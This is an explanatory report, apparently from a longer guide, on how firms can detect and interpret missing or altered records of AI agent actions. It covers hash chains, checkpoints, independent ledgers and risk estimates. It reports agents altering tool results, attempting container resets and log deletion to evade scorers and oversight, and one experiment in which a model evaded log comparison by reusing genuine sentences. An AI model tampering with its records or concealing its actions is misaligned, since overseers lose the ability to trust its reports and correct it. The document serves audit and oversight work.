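*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed version of this method. Before an action, software signs a permit that contains a hash of the authorised request. A closure record then holds a hash of the request as sent, so a difference between the two hashes shows that the request changed after it was authorised. The hash covers only the body of the request, so if the target of a deletion is in the web address, changing the target would not change the hash. Munoz describes an additional signature that would cover the address, but the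 reference software doesn't produce it yet. The IETF has not adopted the proposal.

All the checks so far rely on records that the harness usually writes. The model provider's token counts can serve as an outside check, because providers bill by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model reads and writes. Suppose the provider's usage report shows 60 replies and 48,000 output tokens for a run, while the stored text contains 57 replies and 45,500 tokens. Three replies, totaling about 2,500 tokens, are missing from the stored text. The same comparison should reveal the replies that SWE-agent dropped, since the provider had already produced them.

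The token count has to come from the provider's own report, because a count that the harness copied into its log could be missing along with the text. Providers may also bill for reasoning that they don't return, which makes a complete log look short. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added reasoning tokens, which should make this easier to account for. Comparing each request separately is better, because a short missing reply can go unnoticed in a run's total. A matching count doesn't prove that the text is the same, and it doesn't show what a tool did.

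The strongest check compares the agent's log with an independent record in both directions. Software first looks for events in the independent record that are missing from the log, which are omissions. It then looks for log entries that have no match in the independent record, which may describe things that never happened.

### Three emails in the agent's log and four at the gateway

Zhao's case includes an agent log with three external emails and a mail gateway that delivered four from the same account. With invented times and entry numbers, the comparison could look like this:

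| Gateway delivery | Recipient | Start of attachment hash | Entry in the agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Outside lawyer | 8b1e | 31 |
| 14:06:41 | Outside lawyer | 77d0 | 34 |
| 14:09:05 | Consultant | c318 | None |
| 14:15:22 | Outside lawyer | 2fa6 | 38 |

The agent's log has its start and end markers, its entries run from 1 to 40 without a break, and each email in it has a result. Every check within the log therefore passes, and the email to the consultant appears only in the gateway's record.

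The software should match individual emails by recipient, attachment hash and approximate time, since totals can agree by accident. If the log omitted the 14:09 email but contained an invented one at 14:12, both records would have four emails. Looking for unmatched emails in both records would find the missing email and the invented one.

The comparison doesn't explain the discrepancy. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its harness doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each email. Giving the agent an account that no person uses would help too.

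Matching rules need exceptions for ordinary differences. One tool call with three recipients may produce three deliveries, and a retry may produce two log entries for one delivery. Clocks can differ by a few seconds. The exceptions should be narrow, because a reviewer will never see an email that matches a broad exception.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints

Matching shows whether two records agree. The usual tool for detecting whether anyone changed a record after it was written is a hash chain, in which each new entry includes a hash of the previous one. If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the edit, they have to change entry 3, then entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

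Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain in moments with ordinary software. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges that an administrator who controls both the system's log and its verifier can do this. The administrator can also remove the latest entries, because the first 400 entries of a valid 500-entry chain are themselves a valid chain.

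With digital signatures, the writer signs each entry with a secret key. Someone who can edit the stored file but doesn't have the key can no longer rewrite the log and have it pass verification, though they can still cut off the end. If the harness holds the key, anyone who controls the harness can sign a new version of the log. Moving the key to a separate signing service protects it from theft, but the service will still sign any false entries the harness sends.

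The firm can close part of this gap with checkpoints, which means regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to another party, such as an auditor. Suppose the auditor has received the hash of entry 500. If someone later rewrites entry 430 and recomputes the chain, the hash of entry 500 no longer matches the auditor's copy. If they cut the log back to 480 entries, it has fewer entries than the auditor's count. Entries after 500 are not protected this way until the next checkpoint.

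| Protection | Edit without recomputing the chain | Full rewrite by whoever controls the log and its key | Removal of the latest entries | Event that nobody recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Found, except in the last entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hash chain with signatures | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hash chain, signatures and outside checkpoint | Found | Found up to the checkpoint | Found up to the checkpoint | Missed |

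Agent Flight Recorder uses a hash chain and outside checkpoints. It groups events into batches, of 100 in most of the tests, and combines their hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. The firm can then prove that an event belonged to a batch by disclosing that event's record and about seven hashes, without revealing the other 99 events. Each batch's final hash also includes the previous batch's, so a missing batch breaks the chain. The recorder publishes these final hashes on a public blockchain, so two companies in a dispute can check the log without having agreed beforehand on who should hold the checkpoints.

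Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone found every reordering but missed edits and deletions of the final entry. Adding the batches caught those too. Only the published hashes revealed a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people. There were no false alarms. These results assume that some evidence survives outside the attacker's control. If someone takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, the firm needs a copy stored elsewhere to detect it.

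The protection adds little overhead. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder prepares a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. Most of the tests used synthetic events, but a check on five real SWE-agent runs showed a similar pattern. If the hypothetical firm's 10,000 weekly runs contain 50 actions each, the log would grow by about 256 megabytes a week. At the paper's projected price of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain, publishing the hashes would cost about $11.50 a week.

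Smaller batches shorten the time during which someone could alter new entries unnoticed. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten cut that to ten seconds but cost ten times as much overall. For most internal logs, a regular checkpoint with a trusted auditor should be enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise recommend a public blockchain only where the parties have not agreed on a neutral record holder.

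### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if it contains everything that happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. If an action never reaches the recorder, the chain links the last recorded event directly to the next one.

Zhao proves that no amount of sealing can overcome this limit. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent on Tuesday. In one possible history, the agent sent only emails A and B, both with approval. In another, it also sent email C without approval, but the log omits that email.

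The agent's log is identical in the two histories, with the same two entries, hash chain, signatures and checkpoint at the auditor. Any rule that uses only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Since "true" would be wrong in the second history and "false" would be wrong in the first, the only sound verdict is that the log isn't enough to decide whether the claim is true.

A gateway's record would distinguish the two histories, because it contains email C in only one of them. More frequent checkpoints would not help, because they protect only the entries that the firm submits.

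The claim that every email an agent sent was approved takes less evidence to disprove than to support. If the gateway's records show that the agent sent an email with no entry in a complete record of approvals, the claim is false, even if the firm has lost other records. To support the claim, the firm needs a record that would have revealed any unapproved email. A gateway can provide one only if the agent has no other way to send email.

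The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that the firm's log may omit actions but never includes invented ones. If a harness can also record invented actions, its log is even weaker evidence.

### Tests of a log kept outside the harness

Dai and colleagues compared a hash chain with an outside log on records that were false when first written. They added a hash chain to the record of aider, an open-source coding agent, then made aider omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a comparison with an outside log flagged every one.

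Dai and colleagues call the outside log a ledger. A proxy between the harness and the model records every request and reply, and the agent's environment records each process that starts and each file that changes. Software checks the ledger and the harness's record against each other in both directions. It needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each record format, plus a short list of exceptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

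The 28 runs were an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified. For a harder test, they set the rules before collecting any records, ran three harnesses with a model from a different company, and altered one item in each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions reported only tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

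False alarms were a bigger problem in an earlier test with five record formats. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records under the exceptions listed in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the model traffic has no copy of it. With exceptions added after the researchers had seen the records, the comparison flagged only one unaltered record. A firm should therefore expect to adjust its rules for each harness, then test them on new records before relying on them.

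Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false text that the comparison would accept. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the rule checked only whether the model had written that sentence. A stricter version, which lets each genuine sentence match once, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness, while the original rule flagged none of them.

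A harness can give false information to the model as well as to anyone who reads the record. In another experiment, software changed the output of a failed program test to show a pass before the output reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false result. The environment's log revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it included the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The firm therefore needs an independent record of what the tools did as well as one of what the agent and the model exchanged.

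One operator ran all the tests, which covered five coding harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each. None involved emails, payments or runs lasting several days. The ledger also has weak spots. For example, if a harness alters the last tool result of a run, the ledger contains only an exit code to compare it with.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for the comparison. Given 115 records with one alteration each, one model flagged 49% of them and 5% of the unaltered originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Twenty volunteers, with three reading each record, identified 37% of the altered records by majority vote and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. At the hypothetical firm, software should therefore run the comparison before a case reaches a reviewer and list any mismatches in the case file.

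### What an independent record costs

A firm will probably have to set up the second record itself. Dai and colleagues had a language model audit the source code of 16 open-source agent frameworks, and it found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Only three kept a log that the software adds entries to but never changes. A second model agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source is not public.

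Storage is usually the smaller expense. To check the harnesses' records, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records. Dai and colleagues stored a version that was 2.78 times as large, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the researchers kept each copy. A gateway log with one line per email would be far smaller.

Privacy is harder to manage, because a ledger of model traffic contains every document the agent read and so gives an intruder a second place to find customer data. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields needed to decide a claim, with limits on access and on how long the firm stores it. In the email example, the time, sending program, recipient and attachment hash would be enough. A hash can show that the sent attachment differs from the one in the agent's log, but not what the sent attachment contained.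 Hashing short values such as email addresses hides little, since anyone with a customer list can hash every address on it and compare the results.

The IETF draft also recommends against logging full access tokens, the credentials an agent presents to a service, because someone could steal them from the log and use them. It recommends logging a token's identifier or hash instead.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event under a separate key, so a firm can show an auditor three events out of a thousand. But all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key, and an auditor who obtains that key can read everything in the batch. To make a deleted event unreadable, the firm has to destroy or replace the batch key as well. Whether this meets a legal duty to erase personal data depends on the jurisdiction. If the firm loses the encrypted contents, the published hash proves only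 that a record once existed.

A gateway records only what passes through it, and this is its most serious limit. If the document agent pastes a contract into a web form instead of emailing it, the mail gateway has nothing to record, and its log may still match the agent's perfectly. The firm has to close the other routes or record them too. Dai and colleagues closed the other routes in their 84-run test by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. A firm whose agents need many websites would find this harder, but it could still keep the credentials for payments and email at the gateway, so agents can't use those services any other way.

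Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway on hardware that can prove which version of the software is in use. An outsider could then check that nobody had switched off the recording, although an agent might still find a route outside the protected system.

The people who run the gateway can also alter its log, so it is useful to check a ledger of model traffic against the model provider's copy. When Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, each matched the ledger exactly. For emails and payments, the recipient's server or the bank would hold the equivalent records, which the firm may have no right to obtain.

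A firm can start by testing whether its second record covers the actions that could do the most harm. It could have a harmless test agent send an email and a small payment, delete both entries from a copy of the agent's log, and check that the matching software reports both as missing. It should also have the test agent try each route that is supposed to be closed, because an action missing from both records won't show up as a mismatch.

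## Why records go missing

The checks in the previous section can show that entry 42 is missing, but not why. The same gap could come from a full disk, a setting someone chose a year ago, or an agent that deleted the entry. To find the cause, an investigator has to examine the state of the machine, the logging settings and the records of other runs. The main causes are technical failure, design choices, provider policy, deletion by people, tampering by the agent and tampering by an outside attacker.

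### Technical failures

Logging software often holds entries in a memory buffer and writes them to storage in batches. If the harness crashes, it loses the unwritten entries, and the log stops without an end marker, sometimes halfway through a line. If entries arrive faster than storage can accept them, the buffer fills and the logger may discard some, leaving scattered gaps in the entry numbers at the busiest times. A lost connection usually removes one continuous stretch of entries. Some loggers send those entries later, so the firm should allow time for them to arrive before it treats the gap as permanent.

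The investigator tests for a technical failure by comparing the gap with exit codes, disk space, network errors and restarts on the same machine. If the disk filled at 14:09 and every run on that machine lost its log entries from then on, the disk is the likely cause. But an agent can also cause such a failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, describes agents that apparently crashed their own machines while testing ways to tamper with their transcripts. The machine's records would then show the crash but not what led to it.

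A container reset can be harder to notice. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent works, and a reset returns it to an earlier state. In the OpenAI evaluation, a reset also erased the agent's recent activity from its transcript and returned its memory to the earlier point, but messages the agent had sent to other agents survived. If a log restarts from the restored point, its entry numbers may show no gap. The system that manages the containers should therefore record the time and reason for each reset in storage that the reset does not affect.

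Heavy use can cause losses even when nothing crashes. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and records each decision and result in a shared file. When the system handled one case at a time, the record was complete. When several writers used the file at once, entries disappeared:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
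|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The tests also left 12 torn lines, which are damaged or partial entries. Jing's fix lets only one program write at a time, writes each entry in a single operation and waits until the entry is on the disk. With this fix, each write took about 4.5 times as long. Software that read the file skipped torn lines without warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them.

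These rates come from one system on one Windows computer, and other loggers may do much better. But a firm that tests its logging with a single agent could easily miss the problem. If the hypothetical firm's 10,000 weekly runs contained 50 actions each, and it lost entries at the rate measured with eight writers, about 157,000 of its 500,000 entries would be missing every week. Staff can check for this cause by running harmless test agents in growing numbers and seeing whether the share of missing entries rises.

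### Gaps that the firm designed

Many gaps come from settings that are working as intended. To save storage, a firm may keep only a sample of its runs, such as one in ten, or cut long entries at a fixed length. Sampling removes whole runs at a roughly constant rate, whatever the agents were doing. Truncation leaves many entries of exactly the same length, such as 4,096 characters.

Context summaries are a less obvious cause. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run nears that limit, the harness may replace the older messages with a summary. If the harness saves only its current list of messages, the originals are lost, and a paragraph written by a model may be the only record of two hours' work. The saved list suddenly becomes much shorter at that point, while the run continues normally.

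Other records were never made. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes clients who took three days to discover that they could not find their logs or had never stored them. Some had wrongly believed they were recording certain events. Wityak's cases involved employees who used AI tools without approval, but a firm could make the same mistake with its own agents. If nobody turned on logging for a tool, that tool's entries will be missing from every run.

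Short retention periods can produce a similar gap, with all records before a certain date missing. According to Wityak, firewall records of connections to AI services are often deleted first, although they may be the best evidence of what data left the organisation.

The investigator needs the logging settings from the time of the run, since someone may have changed them afterwards. A dated history of the settings provides them, and a test run with known actions shows whether the logger follows them. A gap can still be harmful even when a setting explains it. Someone may have turned off logging for the payment tool an hour before an unusual payment. Even a routine limit of 4,096 characters can leave the harmful part of a long command out of the log.

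### Reasoning that providers withhold

A reasoning log may be empty because the provider never sent the text. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no display setting returns a Claude model's raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return an empty text field with a signature, an encrypted string containing the full reasoning. The customer can't read the signature, but the harness sends it back so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

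Missing reasoning can look like tampering to someone who does not know the provider's policy. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his session logs and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning. The provider's documentation explained the gap.

OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Its documentation calls the reasoning items that customers receive opaque. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers the older models o3 and o4-mini, says users see the reasoning only in summaries. But a firm can run OpenAI's open-weight models on its own computers, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return their raw reasoning.

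A change of model can remove detail from every reasoning log at once. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return summaries. After that change, a monitor that used the full reasoning would have only a summary written by another model.

Token counts help distinguish withheld reasoning from reasoning that never happened. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response. If a response used 3,000 of them and the log contains no reasoning text, the model reasoned and OpenAI withheld the text. If the count is zero, there was no reasoning to withhold. With Claude, a signature beside an empty text field also shows that the model reasoned.

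A missing reasoning block has more possible causes when the whole block is gone. A Claude model can skip reasoning on a simple request, or the harness may have turned reasoning off. If the harness changes the setting between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's software disables reasoning for that request without returning an error. The harness may also have received a block and failed to save it. An unmodified copy of the response, such as the one a logging proxy keeps, would show whether the harness dropped anything.

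A reply can also be empty because an OpenAI model reached its token limit while it was still reasoning. The customer still pays for those tokens. OpenAI marks the response as incomplete and gives the reason, so the harness should save both fields.

Retention rules can also remove the provider's copy of a response. OpenAI offers a mode in which it does not store responses, which applies automatically to customers with its Zero Data Retention arrangement. This protects confidential data, but the firm can't count on checking its log against the provider's copy later, the way Dai and colleagues did with 708 model calls, so it has to save everything it needs when the response arrives.

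The harness must receive a tool call to carry it out, even when the model's reasoning is withheld. If the call is also missing from the log, the investigator should look for a cause other than withheld reasoning.

### Deletion by people

People delete records for many legitimate reasons. A retention schedule may require staff to remove logs after a year, or a customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased. Other deletions break the law. US federal agencies must report any unlawful alteration or destruction of their records, including threatened destruction, according to the National Archives' *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records*.

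When a person deletes records, the storage system's administrative log usually shows the account, the time and the command. The investigator looks for an authorisation that predates the deletion, such as a retention rule, an erasure request or an approved change. A legal hold, which is an order to preserve evidence, can make an otherwise routine deletion unlawful.

Blackpanda, a security company, describes a case at a Vietnamese outsourcing firm where deletion by people and a short retention period both reduced the evidence. Over several days, two accounts deleted watchlists, automation rules and large batches of automated workflows from the firm's security system. Investigators found no approved change records for the deletions. Both accounts belonged to current employees whose jobs gave them administrator access. The firm had kept logs only from the last quarter of 2025, so the investigators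 could not recover anything earlier.

The administrative log identifies an account, but not necessarily the person who used it. An attacker or an agent with a stolen password would leave the same entry. A missing change record is also weak evidence on its own in a firm where staff often skip the paperwork. The evidence in Blackpanda's case was stronger because the number, repetition and timing of the deletions did not fit normal work. Such cases are easier to resolve if nobody at the firm can delete the logs of their own activity.

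### Alteration or deletion by the agent

An agent can delete records by accident. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space may remove a folder of old logs along with other large files. The action log should then contain an ordinary delete command that fits the request. An agent that tampers on purpose may leave signs in its reasoning, or a recorded result that does not match the command.

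METR's investigation provides the best published count of such tampering. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning that ordinary customers don't receive. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because of container resets, and an unknown share ended early. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that agents had altered.

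All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed a different word. METR found no transcript in which an agent had altered many results to achieve a larger aim.

The true number is probably higher than 96, because METR searched the transcripts with AI agents, which overlooked some alterations that the investigators found in other ways. The missing parts may also have contained evidence. METR could not rule out subtler alterations, which would be designed to be harder to find. It argues that if agents had moved on to serious tampering, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents' methods improved gradually and that the intermediate attempts stayed visible.

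The search agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the search agents' analysis but was not confident it would have detected any. A firm that uses a model to search for tampering should check a sample by hand and, where possible, use a different model from the one under investigation.

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR read, they wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks, and they did not mention hiding anything from people. An altered result still misleads a human reader. The agents' motive suggests that tampering is more likely when an agent expects its log to affect its grade.

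Some agents tried to delete or edit logs inside their own containers, but OpenAI kept the main transcripts elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had tried and failed to erase or change their activity logs. This fits METR's finding that no agent appeared to have changed its transcript afterwards. But the altered results in the 96 transcripts were already false when they were recorded.

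Other agents tried to trigger container resets to remove their recent history. METR saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful reset would have erased some of the evidence. A reset caused by an agent can therefore look like a technical failure. To tell the difference, an investigator can check what the agent was doing before the reset and whether other containers on the same machine reset at the same time.

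The best check for altered results is again a record from outside the agent's environment, but the transcript can also help. METR notes that agents had to take preparatory steps before they could alter results, and those steps remained visible in the transcript. An investigator who finds one false result should therefore read the entries before it and distrust the results after it.

### The Asymmetric Security case

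Investigators with good evidence of what agents did may still be unable to tell why a record is missing. In *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, examined OpenAI agents' activity on government and other websites between March and September 2026. They spent 48 hours on the investigation and used only public data. Some of the agents' tactics had left records "erased or inaccessible", so they could not rule out from public data that the agents had reached sensitive information.

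According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026), agents sent data through a notification service that deletes messages after 12 hours by default. From 14 June they also created private accounts on a website-scanning service, which limited how much of their activity outsiders could see. The Straits Times adds that they opened temporary email inboxes, one set to delete itself after 48 hours.

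Each of these choices could be an attempt at concealment, but each also has an ordinary explanation. The agents may have used the notification service because their own tools could not download the data directly, which would make the 12-hour limit a side effect. Temporary inboxes can receive the verification emails needed to open accounts, and accounts on scanning services can unlock extra features. The private accounts are somewhat stronger evidence of concealment because the agents' earlier scans had been public, but the change would indicate concealment only if the agents chose privacy for its own sake.

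Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents were deliberately covering their tracks or reacting to the constraints of a test. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relays a Financial Times report, quotes the company's co-founder Pippa Thompson as saying deliberate concealment was "possible". Several headlines, including those of The Straits Times and Yeni Şafak, go further than the investigators did and present concealment as a fact.

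The records in this case went missing for more than one reason. A person deleted at least one of them. Majid and colleagues reproduce a wiki page where an agent asked for help with Australian health data, and note that an administrator later removed the page. They could reproduce it only because someone had preserved a copy.

Most of the evidence that could settle what the agents intended is private. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani* reports that OpenAI is the main party with access to the agents' reasoning, while the affected organisations hold some records. Reasoning that mentioned a wish to avoid detection would be strong evidence of concealment, but the lack of any such mention would leave the question open. OpenAI told reporters that most of the activity involved routine research tasks. Smalley (2026) noted on 1 October, in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape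 data from dozens of prominent websites*, that no outside experts had yet confirmed Asymmetric's findings.

### Alteration by an outside attacker

An attacker who breaks into a firm's systems can delete the evidence of the intrusion or change the software that writes the records. Changing the software can leave almost nothing unusual in the log. *The Mail Collector Never Registered* (Wes, 2026) describes an example from the security company ESET involving Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server. Attackers added code to the server's existing mail-processing components, so the list of installed components did not change. The server could then deliver messages normally while copying them for the attackers. ESET attributes the tool with high confidence to Turla, a Russia-aligned group.

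The attackers in this case copied mail and are not known to have altered any agent's log. But the hypothetical firm relies on a mail gateway for its independent record, and an attacker who controlled the gateway could make that record match a false action log. Wes advises against relying on the component list alone. A firm can compare its running code with a trusted copy, look for unfamiliar logins, and check its logs against copies stored elsewhere.

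Some of this evidence may exist only in memory, and a restart would destroy it. Staff often restart systems after a technical failure, so they may erase the evidence of an attack if they mistake it for a crash. If a logging system fails for no clear reason, staff should save a copy of its memory before restarting it.

An attacker can be hard to distinguish from an agent, because the attacker may use the agent's credentials or plant instructions for it to follow. Login records help identify stolen credentials, because commands from an unfamiliar machine point to an attacker. If the attacker planted instructions, the commands come from the agent itself, so the investigator has to look for the planted instructions in the documents and web pages the agent read.

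### What patterns across runs suggest

A single gap is often ambiguous, but other runs can narrow down the cause. Each of these patterns suggests an explanation to test first:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated runs lose entries in the same minute | Outage | Anyone who controls the log storage can delete many records at once |
| Losses rise when more agents run at the same time | Overloaded logger | A deliberate deletion would be hard to spot among the ordinary losses |
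| Every run lacks the same field from one date onward | New settings, software or provider policy | Someone may have made the change to hide later actions |
| One account deletes records in batches | Deletion by the account's owner | Someone else may have used the account |
| One run has a gap just before a sensitive action | Tampering | Random faults sometimes fall there too |

The first pattern suggests that the runs probably had a common cause, but that cause may not be innocent. On 12 July, many of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident stopped at almost the same moment. They came from two batches with different start times, which makes a simple time limit less likely. METR does not know why they stopped. The agents also shared a message board. Before treating such a pattern as an outage, an investigator should check whether the runs exchanged messages or used the same credentials,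 and look for a matching fault in the infrastructure records.

A gap just before a sensitive action deserves an explanation, although most such gaps may still be accidents. Suppose technical faults cause a gap in 200 of the hypothetical firm's 10,000 weekly runs, and each run has 50 actions, one of them sensitive. If the gaps begin at random points, about one in ten, or 20 runs, will have a gap that begins within the five actions before the sensitive one. Suppose also that in one further run the agent removes entries in that window to hide what it is about to do. Tampering then accounts for one of the 21 runs with a gap there, or about 5%, compared with 0.5% of all 201 runs with gaps, so the timing makes tampering about ten times as likely.

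The estimate would be wrong if sensitive actions themselves cause faults. For example, a bulk deletion can overload a database and crash the harness, and the crash can destroy buffered log entries from the preceding seconds. The gap would then appear to begin before the action that caused it. If the same kind of deletion often produces the same short gap in test runs, a fault is the better explanation. An agent could also wait until after the sensitive action to remove the evidence, so a complete record up to that point does not rule out tampering.

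## How to treat a run whose record is incomplete

A firm often has to decide what to do with a run before anyone knows why part of its record is missing. The gap alone doesn't show whether the agent did anything wrong. If the firm assumes that nothing happened during the gap, it could miss a serious action whose log entry was lost, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger. Assuming misconduct would also lead to errors, because a full disk can interrupt logging for every agent on a machine, and the firm would then blame all of them.

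Both rules go further than the evidence supports. It is better to ask separately what the surviving records prove and how likely it is that the run did harm. Even when the records don't establish what the run did, the risk of harm can be high enough to justify a hold.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao proposes three verdicts for a claim that every action of some kind met a stated policy:

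- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the breach is that something was absent, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these applies. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

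Zhao applies these verdicts to the document agent from the earlier examples. The firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it. The new claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a person must have approved it before the agent sent the email. Zhao then considers five sets of evidence:

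| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain | Undecidable, since a configuration doesn't show which emails the agent sent |
| tx-19: the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway agree | This email met the policy |
| tx-23: a confirmation in the chat interface, a delivery at the gateway, and no permission in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, which contradicts the March claim |
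| tx-31: no permission in any surviving record, and no server log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| Four emails at the gateway but three in the agent's log | Undecidable for the fourth email, since a person may have used the same account |

The agent's entry for tx-31 lists no permission and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Without that log, the auditor can't tell whether the agent had a valid permission, and so can't report either compliance or a breach.

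The auditor also found no permission for tx-23, but there the server's log was complete, so no permission covered the email. The email therefore broke the policy, even if the user confirmed it in the chat. Failing to find an item is evidence that it never existed only if the auditor knows the record would have contained it.

Zhao treats the lost log as a separate finding. The firm needed that record and should have kept it, even if a person had approved every email sent in that hour. Listing the failure separately keeps it visible without turning it into an accusation about tx-31.

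One proven breach is enough to contradict the March claim, so tx-31 does not affect the overall verdict. Without tx-23, the claim would be undecidable. Zhao has not tested the method but suggests testing it by deleting records from cases with known answers and counting the wrong verdicts.

When the verdict is "undecidable" and the agent is still running, the firm needs an estimate of the risk to decide whether to pause it.

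### How much a gap raises the risk

As before, 20 of the hypothetical firm's 10,000 weekly runs are harmful. Suppose that accidents destroy 1% of logs regardless of what the agents do, and that 30% of harmful runs also hide their logs. A harmful run then has a 30.7% chance of having no log, which is 30% from concealment plus 1% of the remaining 70% from accidents. For a harmless run the chance is 1%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a run with a missing log is harmful is

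(0.2% × 30.7%) / (0.2% × 30.7% + 99.8% × 1%) = 5.8%.

About 94 of every 100 missing logs therefore belong to harmless runs, so a firm that treated each one as proof of misconduct would usually be wrong. But a run with a missing log still has a 5.8% chance of being harmful, which is 29 times the average risk and 23 times the 0.25% threshold for review calculated earlier.

The result depends heavily on how often logs disappear by accident:

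| Logs lost by accident | Harmless runs without a log | Harmful runs without a log | Chance that a run without a log is harmful | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 38% | 4 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 6 | 5.8% | 26 hours |
| 10%, as in an outage | 998 | 7 | 0.7% | 251 hours |

When a firm repairs its loggers, it loses fewer records, and each missing record becomes stronger evidence that the run was harmful, because fewer records go missing for innocent reasons. Across the table, the number of harmful runs without a log barely changes, while the number of harmless runs without one falls from 998 to ten.

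The 30% is invented, and no firm is likely to know its own figure, but the case for review does not depend on it much. With 1% of logs lost by accident, a missing log would raise the risk to the 0.25% threshold even if only one harmful run in 400 hid its log.

The threshold may be higher for these runs because it was calculated for a 15-minute review that catches 80% of harm. Without an action log, a review might take an hour and catch only 20%. At $80 an hour and with a possible loss of $10,000, the threshold would be $80 / (0.2 × $10,000) = 4%. A missing log in a normal week would still justify a review, but during the outage, a review would be worth its cost only if the possible loss exceeded about $54,000.

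Trying to review every gap during an outage would also delay other cases, because the 251 hours in the table are more than eight times the 30 hours a week that the firm's reviewers have. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes the same problem for regulators who use AI to flag violations. If there are too few people to review the flags, more monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring violations. The firm should therefore rank runs with gaps by how much damage the agents could have done, and review the most serious first.

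### Why averages from the surviving logs mislead

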